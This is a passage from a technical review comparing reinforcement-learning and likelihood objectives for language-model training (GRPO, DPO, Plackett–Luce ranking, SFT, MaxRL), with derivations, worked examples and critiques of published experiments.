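The direction of the step is thus the contrast between correct and incorrect answers, and the standard deviation $S$ sets the group's weight. GRPO's step is proportional to $S$ even though GRPO divides the rewards by $S$, because without that division, as in the variant Dr. GRPO, the step is proportional to $S^2$. The next table gives the multiplier of the contrast for each method, with the likelihood's gradient also averaged over the group.

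| Correct out of 4 | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | Ranking likelihood (times $\beta$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.433 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.292 |
| 3 | 0.433 | 0.188 | 0.271 |

In groups of four, GRPO gives a question with one success the same weight as a question with three. The ranking likelihood gives the question with three 1.4 times as much weight, and in groups of eight it gives a question with seven successes almost twice the weight of a question with one. This difference again comes from the lopsidedness of Plackett–Luce. Because the two methods weight questions differently, their updates summed over a batch generally point in different directions, even when they are parallel on each question.

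If the reference stays fixed, the scores are also guaranteed to be equal only before the first update. A trainer could make them equal at every update by resetting the reference to the current policy before each batch and taking one step per batch. The likelihood would then be used only to compute that step, and the implicit reward would never accumulate across batches to reflect what the policy has learned.

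### Length, clipping and irrelevant alternatives

The comparison so far leaves out parts of GRPO that have no counterpart in the likelihood, such as averaging over the tokens in each answer. This averaging gives a correct answer of 100 tokens four times the coefficient of a correct answer of 400 tokens, while the likelihood gives both the same coefficient if their scores are equal. The updates are then no longer parallel, even with right-or-wrong rewards. Dividing the implicit reward by length would restore the length factor, but the score would no longer be the one that *Direct Preference Optimization* derives from penalised RL.

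Clipping can also set a token's coefficient to zero in later steps on the same batch, whatever the rollout's rank. GRPO usually adds a KL penalty as a separate term, whereas the ranking likelihood uses the reference model only inside the scores.

The Plackett–Luce likelihood assumes Luce's axiom, also known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the odds between two items do not depend on which other items are available. GRPO does not need this assumption because it contains no model of a judge. The axiom can fail when rollouts repeat each other, as rollouts from one model often do. Suppose two of three rollouts are the same solution in different words, and a judge is indifferent between that solution and the third rollout's. The judge would choose the third rollout half the time, but Plackett–Luce with equal scores gives it a probability of one third.

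### The published links between GRPO and DPO

Several papers connect GRPO with DPO, the two-item case of the ranking likelihood. The best known, *It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO* (Wu, Ma et al., 2025), defines a loss as contrastive if its gradient raises the probability of positive samples and lowers that of negative ones, each with some coefficient. Both DPO and GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards fit this definition, DPO with one sample on each side and GRPO with however many correct and incorrect rollouts the group contains.

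GRPO is "secretly" DPO in this sense, but the sense is loose because the definition does not specify the coefficients. Wu and colleagues point out that DPO takes its pairs from a fixed dataset while GRPO generates its own, and they set the KL term aside.

Wu and colleagues argue more specifically that subtracting the gradient of a wrong answer from that of a right one can reduce noise, whereas the usual explanation of GRPO is that a large group gives an accurate baseline. The subtraction cancels what the two gradients have in common, since the same model wrote both answers to the same prompt. By Wu and colleagues' theorem, if the gradients have equal variance and the subtraction has full weight, as in GRPO, the noise falls only when their correlation is above 0.5. The variance is 40% of what the right answer alone would give when the correlation is 0.8, and 140% when it is 0.3.

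When GRPO uses groups of two rollouts, the advantages are +1 and −1 if one answer is right and the other wrong, and zero otherwise. In tests, this version kept 98.1% of the performance of GRPO with 16 rollouts per prompt, using 12.5% of the rollouts and 21% of the training time.

The result is good evidence that GRPO does not need a precise baseline, but weaker evidence about DPO. GRPO is most like DPO when each group has two rollouts, but even then its weight on each mixed pair stays constant, while DPO's falls from 0.5 towards zero as the policy learns the pair. Averaged over many pairs, the two-rollout advantage also equals the reward minus the success rate, so reducing the group to two removes most of the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

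*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) states the correspondence as a theorem. With right-or-wrong rewards and no clipping, GRPO's gradient for a group of $K$ rollouts, $m$ correct and $n$ incorrect, is $\sqrt{mn}/K$ times the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\tau^+) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(\tau^-)$ over all pairs of a correct rollout $\tau^+$ and an incorrect rollout $\tau^-$. This is Bay and Yearick's identity in another notation. DPO's gradient averages the same differences but weights each pair by its own $\beta\sigma(-\Delta)$.

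The theorem is right, but it does not imply, as Truong and colleagues say, that DPO keeps GRPO's direction of optimisation. Both methods sum the same differences with positive weights, but different weights can make the sums point in opposite directions. Suppose the model has a single parameter, which one pair would raise by 1 and another would lower by 0.5. With equal weights, the parameter goes up. If the policy has already learned the first pair, with a gap of 4, and the second still has a gap of 0, DPO's weights for $\beta = 1$ are 0.018 and 0.5. The weighted sum is 0.018 − 0.25 = −0.232, so the parameter goes down.

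Their own experiments also give reason for doubt. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to plan searches and other tool calls. In one version, they sampled four rollouts per question from the current policy and applied DPO to the best and worst.

| Benchmark | DPO on whole rollouts | Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle (web search) | 61.6% | 69.6% |
| 2Wiki (web search) | 61.5% | 77.2% |
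| GAIA (general tool use) | 21.3% | 33.1% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 30.0% | 40.0% |

Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for tasks with many steps, did better than their DPO version on all four. Their full method beat Flow-GRPO only after they added comparisons between individual steps and extra weight for hard pairs. The comparison between Flow-GRPO and the DPO version does not isolate the effect of the loss, because the DPO version used two of the four rollouts and chose them by a score that also penalised long attempts and frequent tool calls. Still, if the two losses gave the same result, one would not expect gaps of 8 to 16 points.

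### A classification that separates them

*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion from *It Takes Two*. Gaikwad's algorithm, Opal, starts from the margin between two responses, which is the difference between their scores. It tries to reduce each method to a standard form with a fixed score for every response, a weight that depends only on the prompt, and an increasing or decreasing function of the margin. Gaikwad treats two methods as equivalent if they reduce to the same form. Of 33 methods, 25 can be reduced, and ten of those share a form with DPO.

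GRPO cannot be reduced to the likelihood of a ranking. Gaikwad's proof uses four responses with rewards 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. When the group contains only the first two, their advantages are +1 and −1, a margin of 2. When it contains all four, the margin between the same two responses falls to about 0.9. The second response's advantage also changes from −1 to about +0.4, because the two added responses have lower rewards.

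The same classification marks ListMLE as reducible. ListMLE, a method from search-engine research, maximises the Plackett–Luce likelihood of a ranking, so the classification puts this likelihood and GRPO in different categories.

Gaikwad's comparison is not decisive, because it applies different tests to the two methods. For GRPO he compares advantages, which are coefficients in the gradient, but for ListMLE he compares scores. The gradient coefficients of the Plackett–Luce likelihood also depend on the rest of the group. At equal scores and with $\beta = 1$, the coefficients of the top two items differ by 1 when they are alone and by 0.33 when two worse items join them. GRPO therefore differs from a likelihood of rankings in its dependence on the distances between rewards, not in its dependence on the group.

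Gaikwad also places policy-gradient methods such as PPO outside his framework, because they weight each response separately and have no margin between pairs. GRPO comes from PPO and works the same way, so "irreducible" is an odd label for it. His finding that GRPO's weights do not fit DPO's form does not really contradict *It Takes Two*, which shows that the gradients of both methods contrast good rollouts with bad ones.

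### Adding a ranking term to GRPO

If GRPO already maximised the likelihood of the ranking, adding that likelihood as an extra term would change little except the step size. *AMIR-GRPO* (Yari and Koto, 2026) adds something close to it, a DPO term for every pair of rollouts in a group whose rewards differ by more than a threshold. It divides log-probabilities by length and adjusts the weight of the DPO terms during training so that neither they nor the GRPO objective dominates.

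They trained three models, with three to seven billion parameters each, on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. Each group had eight rollouts. The table shows accuracy with one sample per question.

| Test | Qwen2.5-3B: GRPO → with ranking term | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.6 → 83.4 | 90.4 → 90.2 | 86.2 → 86.4 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9 → 32.8 | 45.0 → 47.8 | 29.4 → 35.0 |
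| LiveMathBench | 19.0 → 23.1 | 27.4 → 30.2 | 13.9 → 15.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.8 → 2.1 | 4.2 → 5.8 | 3.7 → 5.8 |

The extra term made almost no difference on the kind of problem the models had trained on, but it helped on harder tests. Some of these gains come from very few answers. AIME has 30 questions a year and each model answered each question eight times, so the rise from 0.8% to 2.1% is three more correct answers out of 240.

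GRPO's advantages rise with reward, so they preserve the order of the rollouts within a group and the relative distances between their rewards. Yari and Koto therefore cannot be quite right when they explain the gains by saying that GRPO discards this order because it reduces many pairwise comparisons to one number per rollout. The new term has weights that depend on the policy's scores, and it penalizes a poor rollout separately for each better one. GRPO does neither, and either could account for the improvement.

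### Training on the ranking likelihood itself

Yamashita and colleagues built more or less the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues' derivation describes. Partial-Order Likelihood Policy Optimization (POLPO) samples a group of responses from the current policy, orders them by their test results, and maximises the Plackett–Luce likelihood of that order, using the implicit reward as each response's score. They note that its gradient resembles GRPO's, since both weight each response relative to its group, and call this "a connection between update structures, not an equivalence of objectives".

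The aim was to use several tests at once without combining them into one reward. Suppose three programs face three tests. The first program passes tests 1 and 2, the second passes only test 3, and the third passes only test 1. The first program is better than the third in the sense called Pareto dominance, because it passes every test the third passes and one more. The second program is neither better nor worse than the other two, because it passes test 3, which they both fail, and fails test 1, which they both pass.

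POLPO treats this as a partial order and adds up the probabilities of all complete rankings that respect it. In the example, three rankings put the first program above the third, and their probabilities sum to $e^{s_1}/(e^{s_1}+e^{s_3})$. This is the DPO likelihood for a single pair, and it doesn't depend on the second program's score. For larger groups, a recursive calculation avoids listing the rankings. This calculation added less than 0.1% to training time in the coding experiments.

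#### The FizzBuzz task

The cleanest test uses a tiny policy that writes programs for FizzBuzz. The program must return "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 5, "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, and otherwise the number itself. The policy fills in three branches, each with a divisor between 2 and $M$ and one of the three words, and the program returns the word from the first branch whose divisor divides the input. Each number from 1 to 60 is a separate test case. With $M = 60$ there are about 5.5 million programs, two of which are correct.

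Yamashita and colleagues compared five methods over five random seeds and counted the runs in which the policy learned to write a correct program 90% of the time within a budget of 512,000 programs. The suffix "All" means the method distinguishes only between fully correct programs and the rest, and "Rate" means it uses the share of tests passed.

| Method | $M = 15$ | $M = 30$ | $M = 60$ |
|---|---|---|---|
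| GRPO-All | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| POLPO-All | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GRPO-Rate | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| POLPO-Rate | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| POLPO | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The first two rows isolate the update rule for right-or-wrong rewards, because both methods have the same information and every program consists of three choices, so length does not affect the comparison. Their learning curves nearly coincide, and at $M = 15$ both needed between 131,000 and 132,000 programs on average. This fits the algebra, in which the two updates are parallel within a group at equal scores. It also suggests that the approximation holds reasonably well once the scores differ.

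GRPO-Rate and POLPO-Rate also use the same information as each other, but it is graded, and the two methods no longer behave alike. GRPO did better in the two smaller search spaces and the ranking likelihood did better in the largest, though five seeds are too few to say which is better.

Comparing POLPO with POLPO-Rate isolates the ordering, since both use the likelihood. A variant of the task with divisors 3 and 11 shows why the ordering matters. Of the numbers up to 60, only 33 is a multiple of both. A program with correct branches for 3 and 11 but none for 33 passes 59 tests. A program that handles 33 and the multiples of 3 but not those of 11 passes 56, although it has the branch that the first one lacks. The first program ranks higher by pass rate, but neither program Pareto-dominates the other. After 153,600 programs, GRPO-Rate's policy passed 98% of the tests on average but had only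 a 0.03% chance of getting 33 right, compared with 99.28% for POLPO's.

#### The MBPP scores

MBPP is a set of short Python problems with three tests each. Yamashita and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 374 problems, with eight responses per problem, and tested them on another 500. The table gives the percentage of test problems on which the model's program passed every test, with the standard deviation over three seeds. GRPO-Pareto uses the likelihood's coefficients at equal scores as the advantages in GRPO's update.

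| Method | Ordering | Learning rate, 0.6B and 4B (millionths) | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO-All | All tests passed or not | 2 and 1 | 41.47 ± 0.95 | 66.53 ± 0.31 |
| POLPO-All | All tests passed or not | 2 and 1 | 39.93 ± 1.70 | 66.40 ± 0.69 |
| GRPO-Pareto | Pareto dominance | 2 and 1 | 40.53 ± 0.42 | 66.20 ± 0.35 |
| POLPO-Rate | Share of tests passed | 5 and 5 | 42.00 ± 1.91 | 67.40 ± 2.11 |
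| POLPO | Pareto dominance | 5 and 5 | 44.73 ± 0.61 | 67.93 ± 0.83 |

GRPO-All and POLPO-All use the same ordering and learning rate, so the difference in their results measures the effect of replacing GRPO's update with the ranking likelihood. The replacement brings no gain, and the smaller model does slightly worse with it.

POLPO and POLPO-Rate differ only in how they order responses. POLPO scores 2.7 points higher with the smaller model and 0.5 higher with the larger, but POLPO-Rate's standard deviations are about 2. With only three tests per problem, the two orderings seldom differ. At most about 7% of groups for the smaller model and 2% for the larger contained a pair of responses with conflicting test results. In the other groups, both methods trained on the same order, except in at most 1% of groups, where results differed but no response dominated another.

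POLPO and GRPO-Pareto use the same ordering, so comparing them should show what the likelihood adds. POLPO scores 4.2 points higher with the smaller model and 1.7 points higher with the larger. Yamashita and colleagues conclude that the improvement appears to need both the Pareto ordering and the likelihood, because GRPO-Pareto and POLPO-All both score lower than POLPO.

But the learning rates differ too. POLPO's was chosen by validation, whereas POLPO-All and GRPO-Pareto used the rate chosen for GRPO. GRPO-Pareto also averages over the tokens of each response, while POLPO sums over them.

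GRPO-Pareto omits the likelihood's coefficients that change with the policy's scores, but this probably had little effect in this experiment. With POLPO's $\beta = 0.001$, the log-ratios of two responses would have to differ by 100 for the pair's coefficient to fall from 0.5 to 0.475, which would be unlikely in a run of only about 60 updates. Clipping cannot explain the gap, because each batch got a single update. The learning rate and the treatment of length are more likely causes. Running GRPO-Pareto with POLPO's learning rate and without the division by length would show whether the likelihood has any effect of its own.

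## Fixed data and data sampled from the current policy

The proposed objective averages over a preference dataset that its notation treats as fixed, but DPPO's data change as the model learns. Zhang and colleagues generate each round's trajectories with the current policy in their pseudocode, although their GRPO gradient formula averages over the frozen reference policy. They also select tasks by success rate, discarding those the model always gets right and keeping no more always-failed tasks than tasks with mixed results. The SFT data also depend on the policy, because they target its failures, but they stay fixed during each SFT phase.

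### The missing half of the gradient

Suppose training maximises the average of a quantity $f_\theta(\tau)$ over trajectories from a distribution $q_\theta$. If both depend on the parameters, the product rule and the log-derivative trick give

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q_\theta}[f_\theta(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q_\theta}[\nabla_\theta f_\theta(\tau)] + \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q_\theta}[f_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log q_\theta(\tau)]$$

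In SFT, $f$ is the log-probability of a demonstration and $q$ is a fixed dataset, so the second term is zero. In RL, $f$ is a reward that does not depend on $\theta$ and $q$ is the policy, so the first term is zero.

A derivation that treats GRPO's groups as fixed data keeps only the first half. For a group $c$ of $K$ rollouts from the current policy, the gradient of the average ranking likelihood also contains

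$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log P(c\mid\pi_\theta)\sum_{i=1}^{K}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau_i)\Big]$$

This is a policy gradient with $\log P$ as the reward. It makes the policy more likely to produce groups whose ranking it already predicts well, whether or not those groups contain good answers.

Including this term could make training worse. Suppose each group has two rollouts with right-or-wrong rewards, the policy and the reference both succeed 10% of the time, and $\beta = 1$. A group contains one right and one wrong answer 18% of the time, and the correct ranking then has probability 0.5. Otherwise the rollouts tie, and $P = 1$ because either order is acceptable. The objective is therefore $0.18 \times \log 0.5 = -0.125$. Its derivative with respect to the success rate is +1 from the likelihood term and −1.11 from the dropped term, so following the full gradient lowers the success rate.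 The objective reaches its maximum of 0 if the policy always succeeds, but also if it always fails, because the rollouts tie in every group in both cases.

A trainer can avoid this by treating each batch of rollouts as fixed data and omitting the extra term. But each step then increases the likelihood of a different dataset, and the derivation does not provide a single objective that the whole run maximises.

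The source of the data also changes how failures affect training. On fixed data, a negative coefficient keeps lowering a wrong answer's log-probability, which has no lower limit. When the data is sampled from the current policy, a wrong answer that has become rare seldom appears in a batch, so its log-probability is pushed down less often. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that removing the failures from the dataset gives the objective an upper bound and makes training stable. The training is then SFT on the successes.

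### Training on the model's own samples

Suppose a base model gives a wrong answer, A, with probability 0.6, and two correct answers, B and C, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. The policy has one adjustable score per answer, and each answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. The table shows the direction in which one SFT step on each sampled answer moves the scores.

| Sampled answer | Probability | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
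|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.6 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| B (correct) | 0.3 | −0.6 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| C (correct) | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| Average over all samples | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average with wrong samples set to zero | | −0.24 | +0.18 | +0.06 |

Maximum likelihood on the model's own unfiltered samples has zero expected gradient. This is true of any policy, and is also why subtracting a baseline leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. Individual steps still change the scores, but only at random. If the trainer reuses samples after the policy has changed, the expected gradient pulls the policy back towards the snapshot that produced them.

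*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to analyse SPIN, which compares each demonstration with one of the model's own outputs. In a linear version of SPIN, the outputs come from the current policy and their contribution to the gradient averages to zero, so the expected gradient equals the SFT gradient.

Filtering out the wrong answers changes the result. If the reward $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, only the correct samples contribute to the policy gradient. The last row of the table gives this gradient for the example. One SFT step on the correct samples, with the sum divided by the number of samples drawn, is therefore an unbiased policy-gradient step. In this case SFT and RL have the same data, the same coefficients and the same expected update.

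They separate at the next step. RL draws new samples from the updated policy, while SFT continues with the old ones. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes the relationship after that point with a bound. Since $u \geq 1 + \log u$ for any positive $u$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}[R(\tau)] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[R(\tau)\left(1+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}\right)\right]$$

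provided that the reference can produce everything the policy can. Apart from constants, the right-hand side is the SFT objective on the reference's correct samples. The two sides have the same value and gradient when the policy equals the reference, but the bound loosens as the policy moves away. In the example, a policy that gives B 75% of the time and C 25% has an expected reward of 1, while the bound is 0.77. For a policy that always answers C, the expected reward is also 1, but the bound is minus infinity.

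Methods such as STaR and ReST limit this drift by generating and filtering new samples periodically.

### Two policies that are always correct

Suppose an expert demonstrates answer C. SFT on that demonstration converges to a policy that always answers C. A right-or-wrong reward is the same for B and C, so every policy that avoids A maximises the expected reward. Of these policies, the one closest to the base model keeps B and C in their original ratio of three to one.

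| Final policy | A | B | C | KL divergence from the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the demonstration | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.30 |
| SFT on the base model's correct samples | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| RL with a vanishingly small KL penalty | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Plain policy gradient, stopped at 99% correct | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 1.02 |

The always-correct policy that only answers C has a divergence of $-\log 0.1 = 2.30$ from the base model. The nearest reward-maximising policy has a divergence of $-\log 0.4 = 0.92$, where 0.4 is the base model's success rate. This divergence matters mainly because it may be linked to forgetting.

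The second and third rows are identical, although one uses SFT and the other uses RL. The large divergence in the first row therefore comes from the choice of demonstration, not from the SFT loss.

RL does not always find the nearest policy either. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives the optimum of each round of GRPO with a KL penalty. This optimum multiplies the reference probability of every correct answer by one factor and that of every wrong answer by another, so B and C keep their ratio. Plain gradient ascent on the scores does not preserve this ratio. The policy samples B three times as often as C, so B's score rises three times as fast at first, and B's lead keeps growing.

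A smaller divergence is not always better. The expert may have chosen C for its clarity or safety, which the checker does not measure. SFT can also teach an answer that the model almost never produces. If C were the only correct answer and had a probability of 0.0001, fewer than one in a thousand groups of eight rollouts would contain it. RL would have almost nothing to learn from, whereas SFT could raise C's probability from the first step.

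### What each method maximises across many prompts

On a single prompt, the same policy maximizes any increasing function of the success rate $p$. The choice of function matters when a model trains on many prompts, because it affects how training effort is divided among them. Damek Davis and Benjamin Recht show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that several methods with right-or-wrong rewards perform gradient ascent on the average over prompts of some function $h(p)$. By the chain rule, the gradient from each prompt is $h'(p)\nabla_\theta p$, so $h'(p)$ is that prompt's weight.

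Plain policy gradient has $h(p) = p$. Rejection sampling averages the gradient over the correct answers alone, which leads to the logarithm:

$$\nabla_\theta\log p = \frac{\nabla_\theta p}{p} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\mid\tau\text{ is correct}]$$

If the trainer keeps sampling until it has a chosen number of correct answers, the average gradient of their log-probabilities is an unbiased estimate of $\nabla_\theta\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer. With a fixed number of samples, some groups contain no correct answer, and the method maximizes an approximation to $\log p$.

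The objective of filtered SFT thus depends on how it averages successes. Averaging them within each prompt favours prompts on which success is rare, as $\log p$ does. Pooling the successes from all prompts and averaging once weights each prompt by its number of successes, which in a large batch gives the direction of the plain policy gradient.

GRPO with large groups climbs $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, so its weight is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The table gives the weights, including those for 16 samples per prompt.

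| Method | Function climbed | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, very large groups | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 10.1 | 2.0 | 10.1 |
| GRPO, 16 rollouts | approximation to the arcsine function | 3.7 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Rejection sampling until success | $\log p$ | 100 | 2.0 | 1.01 |
| Rejection sampling, 16 samples | approximation to $\log p$ | 14.9 | 2.0 | 1.01 |

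The logarithm puts most weight on hard prompts, while GRPO gives equal extra weight to hard prompts and to prompts the model has nearly mastered. With 16 rollouts, both effects are much weaker at the extremes because groups with no variation in reward contribute nothing. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) therefore treats the arcsine function as a description of GRPO's behaviour with large groups. Bay and Yearick estimated from the solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight rollouts would be all correct or all wrong.

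Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to $p$ itself. A flexible enough model would reach 100% on every prompt under all of them. They also question whether $\log p$ is a likelihood in the usual sense when a prompt has several correct answers.

### Reinforcement learning as approximate maximum likelihood

In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Tajwar and colleagues (2026) defend the logarithm by separating the final answer from the reasoning that leads to it. A mathematics problem may have one correct answer and many valid lines of reasoning, and $p$ is then the total probability of all outputs that end in that answer. Maximising $\log p$ is ordinary maximum likelihood for the answer, with the reasoning as an unobserved variable. This largely answers Davis and Recht's objection for problems with a single correct answer, but not for tasks such as writing a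 program, where many outputs are correct.

They connect this objective to RL through pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct, which is $1-(1-p)^k$. The series for the logarithm gives

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}, \qquad \nabla_\theta\log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k$$

Plain RL keeps only the first term, the gradient of pass@1. MaxRL keeps the first $T$ terms, which gives a prompt the weight $(1-(1-p)^T)/p$. This weight is 1 when $T = 1$ and approaches $1/p$ as $T$ grows.

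The trainer doesn't need to estimate each term separately. If it draws $N$ samples per prompt and averages the gradient over the correct ones, skipping prompts with no correct samples, the expected result is exactly the sum of the first $N$ terms. This is rejection sampling with a fixed number of samples, and Davis and Recht had derived the same function in another form. In plain RL, extra samples only reduce noise. Here they also bring the objective closer to $\log p$, while in GRPO they bring it closer to the arcsine function.

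In practice, MaxRL subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and then divides by the mean. GRPO divides by the standard deviation instead. For a group of four with one success, MaxRL's advantages are +3 for the success and −1 for each failure, while GRPO's are +1.73 and −0.58. With two successes, both methods give +1 and −1. With three, MaxRL gives +0.33 and −1, and GRPO gives +0.58 and −1.73.

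MaxRL comes closer than the ranking argument to the unification Zhang and colleagues wanted. Its data are prompts with known answers, which do not depend on the policy, and it uses rollouts only to estimate a gradient, so premise 6 holds. If the demonstration is the only correct output, $\log p$ is its log-probability and the objective is the same as that of SFT. Davis and Recht describe an impractical way to run SFT by sampling until the model produces the demonstration. But this version of the unification contains no ranking, and GRPO is not one of its special cases.

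Tajwar and colleagues tested the approximation on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, where a trainer can compute the exact likelihood. They rewarded an image classifier for picking the right label. Plain policy gradient made almost no progress from a low initial success rate, while MaxRL with enough samples closely followed ordinary supervised training. This is direct evidence that reward-based training can reproduce supervised learning with a suitable objective and enough samples.

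Other experiments compared MaxRL with GRPO and with RLOO, a plain policy gradient whose baseline is the average reward of the other rollouts.

- On newly generated mazes, MaxRL with four rollouts per maze beat RLOO with 128.
- A 360-million-parameter model trained repeatedly on GSM8K learned faster at first with GRPO and RLOO, which peaked after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL overtook them at about 30 passes and was still improving at 50.
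- With 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models and 16 rollouts per problem, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks. To reach the same pass@k, it needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times fewer samples, given a perfect checker to pick out the correct ones.

These results favour $\log p$ most clearly when success is rare or the user can draw many samples, but they do not show that it is always the best choice. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) studies weights $p^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma = 0$ gives plain RL and $\gamma = 1$ gives maximum likelihood. It compares them at equal step length so that an objective does not look better only because its updates are larger. The best $\gamma$ depends on the evaluation metric, how easily each prompt's success rate changes, and noise.

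If prompts share no parameters, Zheng's criterion implies that the best weight for a short step is proportional to the derivative of the metric, so plain RL is best for the average success rate. For example, two prompts might have success rates $p = 0.01$ and $p = 0.5$, each controlled by its own log-odds. A short step on $\log p$ then raises the average success rate only about half as much as an equally long step on $p$, because it mostly changes the log-odds of the hard prompt.

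That effort can be worthwhile over a longer run. The next table shows how long exact gradient ascent takes to improve performance on such a prompt, in units of one over the learning rate.

| Objective | From 1% to 50% | From 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 108 | 13 |
| $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 20 | 5 |
| $\log p$ | 6 | 10 |

Under plain RL, the hard prompt takes about eight times as long to reach 50% as the easier one takes to reach 90%. Under $\log p$, the hard prompt takes about half as long as the easier one to reach those same levels. Changing the learning rate would not change these ratios.

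Right-or-wrong rewards do not cover all of DPPO's tasks, some of which have graded scores. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extend MaxRL to rewards between 0 and 1 by treating every threshold as a separate test:

$$J(\theta) = \int_0^1\log\Pr\nolimits_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big(R(\tau) > t\big)\,dt$$

Without the logarithm, the integral is the expected reward. The gradient estimator divides one unit of credit at each threshold equally among the rollouts that exceed it, then subtracts the group's average credit. The second-best of four rollouts gets a coefficient of +0.18 when the rewards are 1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and −0.17 when they are 1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The sign changes in GRPO too. A likelihood can therefore be sensitive to the distances between rewards if it models the rewards themselves and not only their order.

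In experiments, the method learned to solve mazes from an initial success rate of 0.01%, where methods based on expected reward failed. On a task of making programs faster, GRPO and RLOO collapsed into copying the input, while the method kept finding improvements.

### Why online training still wins

Swamy and colleagues prove theorems about what RL from human feedback gains by training a separate reward model rather than fitting the policy directly to the comparisons, as DPO does.

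Under ideal conditions, fitting a reward model and then optimising a policy against it gives the same policy as maximising the likelihood of the comparisons directly. This equivalence requires the available reward models to be exactly the log-probability functions of the available policies. The reward model must be fitted by maximum likelihood, the policy must maximise reward plus an entropy bonus, and both optimisations must be exact. If a reference policy replaces the entropy bonus, the result matches DPO, provided the policy class contains the unrestricted optima.

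This equivalence applies to the fixed comparisons. The policy's own samples add no new information about people's preferences, because the reward model that labels them was trained on the same comparisons. But in GRPO with a rule-based checker, each verdict can provide information that no earlier dataset contained, so the theorem does not justify treating GRPO's rollouts as a fixed preference dataset.

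Online training did better even in the setting the theorem describes. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss and the same hyperparameters throughout. For the online version, they drew 25 summaries per post, ranked them with the reward model and trained on the best and worst. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports how often GPT-4o preferred each model's summary to a human-written one.

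| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online and offline DPO started from the same SFT model and used the same number of training steps and the same regularisation, so none of these explains the gap between them. Swamy and colleagues then tested several other explanations.

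One proposed explanation for online training's advantage over offline DPO was that additional samples make optimisation easier even if they add no information. But adding prompts from the SFT dataset nearly tripled the online data and barely changed the win rate. Another was that reward models benefit more than policies from varied data. Yet online training still improved on offline DPO when all the comparisons came from a single SFT model.

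A separate reward model predicted held-out preferences more accurately than one built from the policy's log-probabilities, and adding DPO's reference policy to the latter reduced its accuracy further. The more accurate models were also better at picking the best of many new summaries. These results don't explain why models with the same starting point and data should generalise differently.

Their preferred explanation is a gap between generation and verification. Recognising a good summary may be simpler than writing one, so learning a good reward model may take fewer examples than learning a good policy. RL then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas offline training searches among all policies. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries almost as well as one as large as the policy.

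If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when checking is as hard as writing. Two experiments fit this prediction. For two-word summaries, online DPO improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point. When the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a particular human summary, online training did not help, although another pass of offline DPO helped slightly.

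Both results have other possible explanations. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better, which should also shrink the advantage of online data. With ROUGE-L, the reward model has to predict the wording of a reference summary that it is not given. It may have been inaccurate, in which case online training would fail whatever the cause of its usual advantage. Measuring the reward model's accuracy in each experiment, and holding coverage constant while varying the difficulty of checking, would help to separate these explanations.

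## Other ways of writing the two methods as one

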